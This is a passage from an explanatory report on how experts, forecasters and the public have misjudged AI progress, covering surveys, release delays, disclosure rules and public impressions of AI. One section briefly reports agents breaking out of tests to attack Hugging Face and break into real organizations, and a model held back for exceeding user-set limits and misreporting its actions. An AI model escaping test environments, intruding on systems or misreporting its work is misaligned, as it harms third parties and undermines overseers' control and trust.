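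The 68 forecasts also contain less information than 68 separate questions would, because they come from only 14 questions, which the panel asked about several years and at several levels of confidence. The question about sales of drugs discovered with AI accounts for nine of the forecasts. Some of the other questions are about investment, electricity or adoption, so they measure expectations about business as much as about what AI can do.

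The two groups also overlap a great deal. Murphy and colleagues measure the gap with Cliff's δ. They pair every expert with every member of the public and calculate

δ = (share of pairs in which the expert expects more progress) − (share in which the member of the public does)

The result was 0.16. If there were no ties, the expert would expect more progress than the member of the public in 58% of pairs. Whether someone is an expert therefore predicts rather little about their forecast.

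Experts and the public almost certainly both underestimated AI progress in mathematics, and the public was further off. When the panel asked for the best AI score by the end of 2030 on the easier tiers of FrontierMath, the median expert forecast 75% and the median member of the public forecast 50%. Only 23% of experts and 6% of the public put their central forecast at 90% or more. By September 2026, AI had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier.

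Drug discovery is less simple, because the public expected more than the experts at first and less later:

| AI-discovered share of sales of new drugs in the US | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| 2040 | 25% | 15% |
| Growth over the 13 years | about 16-fold | 6-fold |

On this question, the public expects slower growth but doesn't underrate current AI. If people think about AI this way in general, they could have a fair idea of what it can do in any given year and still be surprised a few years later.

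### Where the public expected more

The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or help substantially to solve one, by 2030. The public gave a higher chance, according to Stanford HAI. This was one of the most demanding achievements on the list. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected the seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one when the panel answered. Specialists may have known better how hard these problems are. One mathematician on the panel contrasted them with olympiad problems, which gifted pupils solve in an afternoon with known methods.

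The public also seemed to expect more from AI when asked about overall progress. The panel described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and the public gave the rapid scenario 26% on average, compared with 23% for the experts. These numbers are hard to interpret because the panel asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid progress" in 2030 as the best description, rather than how likely rapid progress was.

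The pseudonymous writer titotal explains the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*. Suppose someone believes that there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, she still expects 10% to do so. Her best forecast of the panel's vote is then

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

One respondent answers 26%, although she thinks rapid progress has only a 20% chance. Another might not notice the difference and write 20%. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question this way. The report had presented the answers as probabilities, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording after the criticism.

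The institute replied that it needs questions it can score, and that votes can be counted even if people disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. It added that its main findings rest on many other questions. Both replies are reasonable, and the error doesn't affect the forecasts of test scores. But a gap of three percentage points on this question is too small to show that the public expects faster progress than experts do.

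Another survey suggests that the pattern may still be real. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, presented three scenarios to economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Klement, in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, reports that AI specialists and the public gave rapid progress somewhat more weight than the superforecasters did. People may have a general belief that AI is moving fast but still give low estimates when asked how fast.

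### Forecasts that results soon overtook

LEAP is new, but AI progress has already exceeded some of its forecasts. In late 2025, the panel's median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

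The surprise was smaller than it sounds. A reader pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, so each one is worth nearly seven percentage points. Before GPT-5.2, the best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, which is four more than any earlier model but only two more than those models combined.

The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon also fell behind quickly. Here the question used the 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these median forecasts:

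| Group | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | Year in which it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Claude Mythos to its chart with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, already longer than the public had forecast for December.

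The forecasts for eight hours imply that progress will slow sharply. The median member of the public expected the rise from 3.1 to eight hours to take more than ten years. One expert on the panel had interpreted METR's results as a four- to tenfold rise each year. Even at fourfold, the horizon would grow from 3.1 to eight hours in about eight months, reaching eight hours early in 2027. Progress may well slow, and METR's measurements are least certain for long tasks, as explained in the previous section.

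Superforecasters were the most cautious group in 2022, but on this panel they expected faster progress than the experts. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the panel estimated AI's effect on society by 2040 on a scale that went up to 10. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose the most, by 0.39, compared with 0.20 for the experts and 0.07 for the public. The public started lowest, so the gap between it and the other two groups widened.

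### What date experts give for AGI

In the same survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If this did happen, the experts' median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

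News reports that "experts expect AGI by 2050" leave out the condition. An expert who thinks the condition has an 80% chance of being met, and that AGI would then have a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, gives only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 overall (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4). The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). That is halfway between the conditional figures of 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, so the expert's unconditional median would be about 2057.

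These forecasts also give the date when most panelists would agree that AGI exists, which might be some time after it first does. The dates therefore include some delay before specialists recognize AGI, and the answers don't show how long that delay is.

AI would probably reach this kind of AGI before it outperformed humans at every task, because the definition excludes physical work and allows AI to fail at a tenth of the tasks.

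### Forecasts that were accurate or too fast

Some people did not underestimate AI progress. At the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked its readers to predict that year's AI results. Epoch AI later reviewed the answers of 421 people, most of them early in their AI careers. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
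|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

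The participants' forecasts were very close on two benchmarks, moderately wrong on two and far too low on one. The short interval partly explains their accuracy. A forecaster in 2022 had to look three years ahead, past several generations of models, while these participants had to look only one year ahead and knew the latest scores. They also followed AI closely and expected it to improve quickly. Their results still show that forecasting AI is possible. Those who expected HLMI after 2030 did about as well as those who expected it sooner, so accuracy on the benchmarks gave little guidance about whose HLMI date to believe.

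The forecasters made their largest errors about the world outside the laboratory. They expected about half the revenue that the AI companies earned, and more than three times as much public concern as there was. If people who follow AI closely overestimate how much others think about it, they may also overestimate how quickly the public would notice that AI had overtaken humans.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have sometimes moved later. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median date for the first general AI system moved decades earlier between 2020 and 2024, but during 2025 it moved from roughly 2031 to roughly 2033. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows the same shift among named forecasters. Only one of those who revised their dates in 2025 moved them earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised a date moved it earlier.

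*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within about two years. When the group checked its predictions for 2025, it found that most of the events had occurred roughly on schedule, but measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario has AI overtaking the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would take 35 months, until early 2028. *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of progress by much less than the forecasters of 2022 had underestimated it.

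AI Impacts has the longest record of forecast dates for HLMI. Its first survey, in 2016, gave a 50% chance by 2061. A separate study, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), surveyed researchers in 2019 and put the 50% date at 2060. It also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents, whose combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. Later AI Impacts surveys gave 2060 in the summer of 2022, 2047 in the autumn of 2023 and 2042 in December 2024.

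The forecast date hardly moved for six years, then came forward by 13 years in little more than one, during which ChatGPT was released. The respondents weren't all the same people, which may explain part of the change, but many researchers seem to have revised their expectations at the same time as the public first tried ChatGPT. Having better access to the research than the public did seems to have given them little advance warning.

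A good forecaster shouldn't be able to tell in which direction her next revision will go. If she expects to raise a probability next month, she already has a reason to raise it today. In symbols, her present probability equals the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later:

*P*(today) = E[*P*(next month)]

When forecasts are repeatedly revised in the same direction, it suggests that the forecasters had ignored something. The dates in the AI Impacts surveys have moved in one direction since 2022, although that is only three surveys. The individual forecasters have moved their dates both ways, which seems like a better sign but may mean only that they overreact to the latest models.

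None of this proves that 2042 is too late, because nobody can check a forecast for HLMI until HLMI arrives or the forecast date passes. The same survey's date for every occupation was 56 years later, and even a perfect record of forecasting benchmarks wouldn't show which of the two dates to use.

### Company leaders, and the kinds of question people get wrong

The leaders of AI companies make the most prominent forecasts, and people disagree about how accurate these have been. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had scored five well-known predictions, four of them as wrong. The correct one was that AI would achieve a gold-level score at the mathematical olympiad. Among the wrong ones, Elon Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that AI would soon write 90% of code, and Sam Altman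 of OpenAI had said that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The fourth came from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who doesn't run a company. He said in 2016 that AI would make radiologists unnecessary within about five years.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. He says his own forecasts from March 2025 also underestimated progress.

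These two verdicts conflict less than they appear to, because the Ledger and Todd score predictions differently. The Ledger marks a prediction as missed if the event hasn't happened by the deadline, whether it happens six months later or never. It also selects the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than average. Todd measures how late the predicted events were. A leader whose every prediction came true a year late would score zero in the Ledger and fairly well with Todd. A forecast that is off by a year is still useful to a student choosing a career, but it may be no better than a wrong one for someone who has to decide this month whether to hire staff.

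Forecasters' accuracy also depends on the kind of question. Musk, Altman and Hinton were wrong in broad claims about intelligence and jobs. Optimists were right about the olympiad, a test with a marking scheme, where superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of success. Panelists who expected slow progress often mentioned self-driving cars, which companies had promised for years before they worked. Driverless cars provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024.

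Forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress mainly on tasks that a computer can practise and a program can mark. Most of the bold promises that failed were about replacing people in whole jobs or about machines in the physical world. The last task AI masters is more likely to come from this second group. Someone who learned from 2022 to 2026 that AI always arrives sooner than experts think could therefore be right about the next ten benchmarks and still expect AI to outperform humans at every task much sooner than it will.

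## What AI companies release and what they keep internal

Forecasters revise their expectations when they see new results, and AI companies largely decide when anyone sees them. A frontier model exists for weeks or months before the public can use it, and some models are never released. Until a model is released, the developer's staff know what it does, a few outside testers and customers know part of it, and everyone else depends on what those people say.

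### From training to general release

Researchers learn what a new model can do before its training ends, because they save copies along the way and test them. The company can also use these copies for its own work. In September 2026, OpenAI used an unreleased model on hard mathematical problems while the model was still training, and switched to a better copy during the project. Nobody outside the company can check anything at this stage.

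On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that tests of GPT-6 Astra over the previous few days had shown large advances in programming and cybersecurity. The company could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of danger in its safety rules. OpenAI had come to this conclusion only the night before, so the announcement was quick, but it gave outsiders only a risk category and no model to try for themselves.

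Outside testers also examined Astra before its release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on tests and risks published at launch, covers evaluations by the UK government's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, which tests AI for deceptive behaviour. Such testers can contradict a developer's account, but the developer decides which model they get and for how long. The system card is more than 70 pages long, and its section on OpenAI's internal use of Astra takes up less than one page.

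Selected customers got access next. Fortune (2026) reported on September 1 that a small group of "alpha testers", including the US government and some companies that OpenAI declined to name, would get Astra's full cybersecurity abilities. Other businesses had early access to the ordinary version. For example, the maker of the programming agent Devin already had results from its own internal benchmark by launch day, and OpenAI quoted them in its announcement.

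General release began on September 3 with a limited set of organizations, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. OpenAI dates the worldwide rollout of GPT-6 in ChatGPT to October 7. Even then, users did not get all of the model's capabilities. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public version reviews code for security flaws but refuses to write programs that exploit them. Users can't tell from the refusal whether Astra could write such programs.

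Anthropic sells one model in two versions. Anyone can buy Claude Fable 5.2, but Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, is available only to organizations that pass a check, as TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) explains.

### Public attention follows products

ChatGPT made AI a subject of everyday conversation, but most of its abilities were not new. OpenAI released it on November 30, 2022, and built it on a model from its GPT-3.5 series. Developers had been able to pay for similar models for months. OpenAI trained the model for conversation, gave it a simple chat page and made it free to use. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its release.

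When the public was discovering what AI could do through ChatGPT, released in November 2022, OpenAI already had a much stronger model, GPT-4, which it had finished training that August. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Microsoft then revealed that its Bing chatbot had been running on GPT-4 for five weeks, so many people had used the model without knowing it.

GPT-5 continued AI progress at about the usual pace, but many people concluded that progress had stalled. OpenAI launched the model on August 7, 2025, after encouraging very high expectations. Users complained about its colder tone and the loss of GPT-4o, an older model, which OpenAI brought back for paying customers within days. A fault in the software that chooses between fast and slow versions of GPT-5 also made it seem less intelligent on its first day. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that weekend that predictions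 of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong.

METR's measurements showed no slowdown. In its table of January 2026, the time horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released 164 days later. The number of days per doubling is

164 / log₂(214/60) ≈ 89

which matches METR's estimate for the whole period since 2024. METR later lowered its values for recent models by up to 20%. Even with the full reduction, GPT-5 would be well above the older trend of one doubling every seven months.

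People probably expected more of GPT-5 because of its name. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, GPT-4 scored 125.8 and GPT-5 scored 150, but OpenAI's o1 had already reached 142.3 in December 2024, so about two-thirds of the improvement had been released under other names. Users who compared GPT-5 with the model they had used the week before correctly saw a small improvement, but that comparison left out most of the progress since GPT-4. A model that surpasses people at the last remaining task could disappoint users in the same way if its predecessor could already do nearly everything.

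### How long the delays are

Companies seldom say when their staff began using a model. The delays below start from the earliest date on which public evidence shows each model existed, so most of the true delays are probably longer.

| Model | Earliest dated evidence | General release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, end of training | March 2023 | 7 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026, METR's test | None; Claude Fable 5 followed in June | About 3 months to a later model |
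| GPT-6 Astra | Early August 2026, internal tests | From September 3, 2026 | About 4 weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September 2026, OpenAI holds it back | None; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17 | About 7 weeks to a later model |
| OpenAI's mathematical model | August 28, 2026, in training | None by November 29 | Over 3 months so far |

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organizations, because it was unusually good at finding security flaws. The public could read about the model and see METR's score for it, but couldn't use it.

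OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company held it back because it wasn't good enough at staying within the limits users set and at telling them what it had done. A model can have these faults and still be more capable than any model on sale. On September 29, OpenAI released a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertised as close to Astra in intelligence at a fifth of the price.

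A delay of a few months matters more when progress is fast. If time horizons double every *D* days and a company keeps its best model to itself for *m* days, the best public model is behind by a factor of

2^(*m*/*D*)

If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every 89 days, a three-month release delay means the internal model can handle tasks about twice as long as the public one can.

### A proof from an unreleased model

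OpenAI's *Safety overview* of September 3 called Astra the most capable model the company had "ever broadly deployed". By then OpenAI had a stronger model, and agents running on it were already working on one of the best-known open problems in mathematics.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians did not know whether, under these equations, a flow that starts smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that a flow can do this, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official statement of the problem allows such a force. The median expert on the LEAP panel had thought it unlikely that AI would solve any of the seven problems by 2030.

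OpenAI told some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to find one that breaks down. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about frictionless fluids in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution and passed useful ideas between the groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and finished on September 5, which was 88 hours after the first agents started. Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

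The public heard about the proof three days after the agents found it, probably in part because OpenAI thought it had competitors. It had started the project after hearing a false rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. *The Million-Dollar Question of AI-Driven Research* (Im, 2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had actually solved a version of the frictionless problem, which they announced on September 7. So OpenAI's researchers had a badly garbled account of work elsewhere, even though they were much closer to events than the public.

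The two mathematicians had used OpenAI's tools for their drafts, and Buckmaster asked whether the company's model had trained on those drafts. OpenAI denies that it or its agents saw the work before publication. It can't rule out that anonymized data from the mathematicians' sessions helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

By the end of November, mathematicians had not finished checking the proof. The computer-checked Lean version is strong evidence that OpenAI has a valid argument. But on October 6 a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Dreamers explains that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which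 offers the prize, waits at least two years after publication and requires general acceptance of a proof before awarding it. Official recognition therefore can't come before late 2028. OpenAI says it will not claim the money.

On October 6 OpenAI also published 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of results, and OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. If each group answers one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of the problems.

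As of November 29, about 42% of the main results had a proof checked by computer in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Experts had found a serious error that led to the withdrawal of three manuscripts within two days, and OpenAI had corrected others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but some of the unchecked proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

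Mathematicians can check an AI model's proof without using the model, but they cannot check how the model found it. OpenAI says that nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Sutherland would treat this claim as unverified until outsiders can repeat it with the model. An independent advisory group had recommended that AI companies publish their prompts and computing costs. OpenAI published no prompts and only an average cost, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, rather than costs for individual problems. By contrast, Meta said in the same week that its Muse Spark model had helped mathematicians solve five open problems through an ordinary chat window, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). Anyone with access to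 that chat window can try to repeat the work.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to list the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Such a list would be more useful than the proofs for judging whether AI outperforms people at every task, because a single failure can show that it doesn't. While a model remains internal, its developer knows far more than anyone else about where it fails.

### What companies have to disclose

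A company may need time to find out what its own models have done. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI worked out only on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. It then paused some internal uses of its frontier models while it improved security.

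Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests. The earliest break-in happened in April, so the public learned of it at least three months later. Anthropic may also have discovered it late, so the delay doesn't show that the company concealed it for three months.

California has the most specific American rules on internal models. Since January 2026, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish their methods for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risk from internal use, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. But the state can keep these reports confidential,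 and a developer must publish a report on a model only when it releases that model.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state.

The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ calculations in training. The Commission can therefore learn of a model before its release. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice also promise to give the Commission a detailed safety report by the time they put a model on the European market. The Act largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market.

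Under these rules, governments get more information than the public does, and most of it is about danger. A company whose internal model had become better than any lawyer or accountant could obey all three sets of rules without telling the public. Officials might not find out either, unless the ability created a catastrophic risk.

### Pressure to reveal and to exaggerate

Companies also have strong reasons to show what their models can do. Impressive results help persuade investors, and Bloomberg reported in November that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days that month, so if a company kept its best model secret, a competitor might soon sell something similar.

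The same incentives encourage companies to exaggerate. On October 26 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved part of another Millennium problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. Five outside physicists accepted the result on November 10 and released about a million lines of Lean code, but not the model's 1,147-page written proof, which they did not claim to understand fully. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, calls the proof a very important milestone. Peter Woit of Columbia University argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI's announcement was misleading, because the official problem explicitly excludes the weak kind of existence proof that the model produced. A layperson has no good way to judge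 whether the announcement was misleading.

Exaggeration makes true announcements less convincing. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's internal model outperforms people at every task. They expect the company to announce this with 90% probability if it is true, and with 45% probability if it is false. After an announcement, they should put the chance at

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.45) ≈ 46%

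The company could tell the truth on the first day, and a reasonable person would still think it more likely to be false.

Employees sometimes speak out too. The Hornet, a newsletter for business leaders, reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the race to build superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there and stayed, put the odds of human extinction within the decade above 10%. The public can learn from such warnings that some insiders are alarmed, but can't use them to check what an unreleased model can do.

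Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, provide better evidence because researchers can test them without the developer's permission. In 2026 Epoch AI estimated that they trailed the best closed models by about four months. That estimate leaves out the time a closed model spends inside the company before Epoch can test it. If that period is three months, open models are seven months behind the best internal ones. If time horizons double every 89 days, the best internal models have about five times the time horizon of the best open ones. The lag could grow if leading companies use their internal models to speed up their own research, or if the developers of open models stop publishing them.

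Physical work is harder to hide than mathematics. A company can run 10,000 agents in a data centre without outsiders noticing, but robots that rewire old houses or care for frail people have to practise in real homes and with real people. If physical tasks are among the last that AI masters, a company could hide an AI that outperforms people at most computer work more easily than one that outperforms them at everything.

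## How people form their view of what AI can do

Anyone can try a released AI model, but people use different versions for different tasks. In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a member of OpenAI's founding team and a former director of AI at Tesla, described two groups who talk past each other. One group tried the free version of ChatGPT at some point in the previous year and remembers its mistakes. The other pays for the newest agents, which carry out long computer tasks by themselves, and uses them professionally for programming, mathematics or research. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* summarises his view that the first group's opinion is out of date, while the second has watched AI improve enormously within a few months.

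His example was ChatGPT's voice mode. People had shared videos of it failing at simple questions, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash. In the same month, the best programming agent OpenAI sold could work for an hour and reorganise an entire code base. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model, from about the time of GPT-4o. When asked, it gave April 2024 as the end of its knowledge. Many people would assume that the AI they can talk to is the most advanced one.

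Karpathy's other reason is that AI has improved most at technical work, so even someone who pays $200 a month may notice little change if they mostly want search results, advice or help with letters. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. With code, a computer can score millions of attempts by running tests, without human help. But no program can reliably rank two condolence letters, so feedback on letters is slower and less certain. Karpathy adds that companies concentrate on programming because businesses pay well for it.

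This explanation fits the benchmark results, where the fastest gains have been in mathematics, code and games with clear rules. But Karpathy based his two groups on what he saw on social media, and he belongs to the more impressed group.

### Who uses which version

People who pay the same price for AI differ widely in how much they use its reasoning. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) measures this in reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model produces while working through a problem before it answers. Among subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many as the typical subscriber. Among active users of the business version, 14% had never used reasoning and 19% had never used data analysis.

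Karpathy's contrast between free and paid versions is therefore too simple. Many people have a subscription to a strong model but seldom give it anything difficult to do. OpenAI's figures are limited, though, because reasoning tokens measure how much reasoning the model does, and a request for a recipe doesn't need much. OpenAI also left out free users, whose inclusion might have widened the gap, and the heaviest users, who have more expensive plans or connect their own software to its models. The company wrote the document to persuade governments to use more AI.

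A product change can alter what people see AI do without any effort from them. GPT-5 automatically selected when to use reasoning. In August 2025, days after its launch, Sam Altman said that use of reasoning models had risen sharply among free and Plus users (Çelebi, 2025, *OpenAI now gives all GPT-5 users more reasoning power*).

People who build software with AI agents are at the other extreme. Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes that about 500 accounts contributed to OpenAI's public Codex repository between April 2025 and June 2026. It had three frontier models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to make each change without AI. By these estimates, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing share of days. The models' estimates may be wrong, and people who work on OpenAI's own programming tool aren't typical programmers. Still, someone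 who has had such a day will find it hard to take the car-wash video seriously as evidence about AI.

Seeing a strong AI system at work doesn't always change people's minds. Furze (2026), in *We Can't Understand What We Can't See*, describes a school where every teacher had watched AI complete assignments well in most subjects. Some still designed assessments they believed AI couldn't do, or carried on as before. This is one school leader's account, but it suggests that a demonstration may impress people without changing what they expect of AI in their daily work.

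### How far out an old impression is

The formula for delayed releases also applies to old impressions. If time horizons double every *d* months, an impression that is *a* months old is out by a factor of

2^(*a*/*d*)

| Age of the impression | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 8 | 3.3 |
| 24 months | 64 | 11 |

In January 2026 OpenAI was still using a doubling time of seven months for AI models' time horizon. The blogger Dubach gives about 4.2 months for METR's data since 2023. Progress in the year to February 2026 was faster than either. By Dubach's figures, the time horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, so someone who had last looked a year earlier would have underestimated it by a factor of 12.

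A person's impression of AI is as out of date as the model they used, which can be much older than their memory of using it. Someone who tried the voice mode in April 2026 was using a model about two years old. If they still rely on that conversation six months later, their impression is about 30 months out of date.

None of this means that AI became eight or 12 times as capable in a year. METR's software tasks, as Dubach notes, are cleaner than real work, and the effect on any particular task depends on how long the task is. Take a model whose time horizon grows eightfold, from two hours to 16, and set β in METR's formula to 1 for simplicity:

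| Length of the task for a skilled person | Success with a 2-hour horizon | Success with a 16-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 96% | 99.5% |
| 1 hour | 67% | 94% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 67% |

A user who asks a hundred five-minute questions would see about four failures with the old model and perhaps one, or none, with the new one, and could easily miss the difference. A programmer who assigns day-long jobs would see the model go from failing at most of them to completing most of them. So everyday questions can be too easy to reveal improvement, even when the user has the latest version and pays attention. These figures are calculated from a formula, not measured in an experiment, and real models also fail at some short tasks for reasons unrelated to length.

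*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) makes the mistake that the table is meant to prevent. It starts from a doubling every seven months and concludes that AI systems become "over three times more capable each year" and will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years. The multiplication is right, but what doubles is the length, in hours, of the software tasks that AI systems complete with a 50% success rate. On the five-minute task, where one model already succeeds 96% of the time, no future model can succeed even 5% more often.

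### Generalising from a mistake

The forum post *Bimodal AI Beliefs* describes how a newcomer who has heard big claims about a chatbot might test it, asking harder and harder questions about a subject they know. Eventually it gets a detail wrong, and they decide it is a toy. Someone who uses the chatbot every day at work sees more errors but forgives them because it is useful overall. The post predicts that opinions will split into two clusters, much like Karpathy's groups, but offers no data.

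*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested the hypothesis that people judge AI as they would judge another person, and so treat failure at something easy as a sign of general incompetence. With people, this makes sense. Suppose good mathematicians get an easy sum wrong 1% of the time and poor ones 30% of the time. An observer who starts with even odds and sees one mistake should put the odds at 30 to 1 that the person is poor at mathematics. But suppose a strong AI gets 10% of sums wrong, easy or hard, and a weak one gets 30% wrong. The same mistake then gives odds of only 3 to 1 that the AI is weak.

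Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. The model got 82% right and the average person 67%, and the problems that people found hard were no harder for the model. Other participants then predicted performance, 222 of them for a randomly chosen person and 911 for ChatGPT. When the share of people who got a problem wrong was 10 percentage points higher, participants lowered their prediction by 6.5 points for a person and by 3.2 points for ChatGPT, although the correct adjustment for ChatGPT was close to zero. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

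The same researchers ran a field experiment with a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They picked pairs of real conversations in which the chatbot had misunderstood the user and given a useless answer. In one conversation of each pair, the mistake was understandable, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the parent had asked which brand to buy. In the other it was bizarre, such as recommending baby food. Parents rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless, but those who saw the bizarre ones lost 75% more trust. Afterwards 39% of them asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the understandable mistakes. Only about six people (1.3%) in the first group and 15 (3.3%) in the second went on to use it, so the effect on use is much less certain than the effect on trust.

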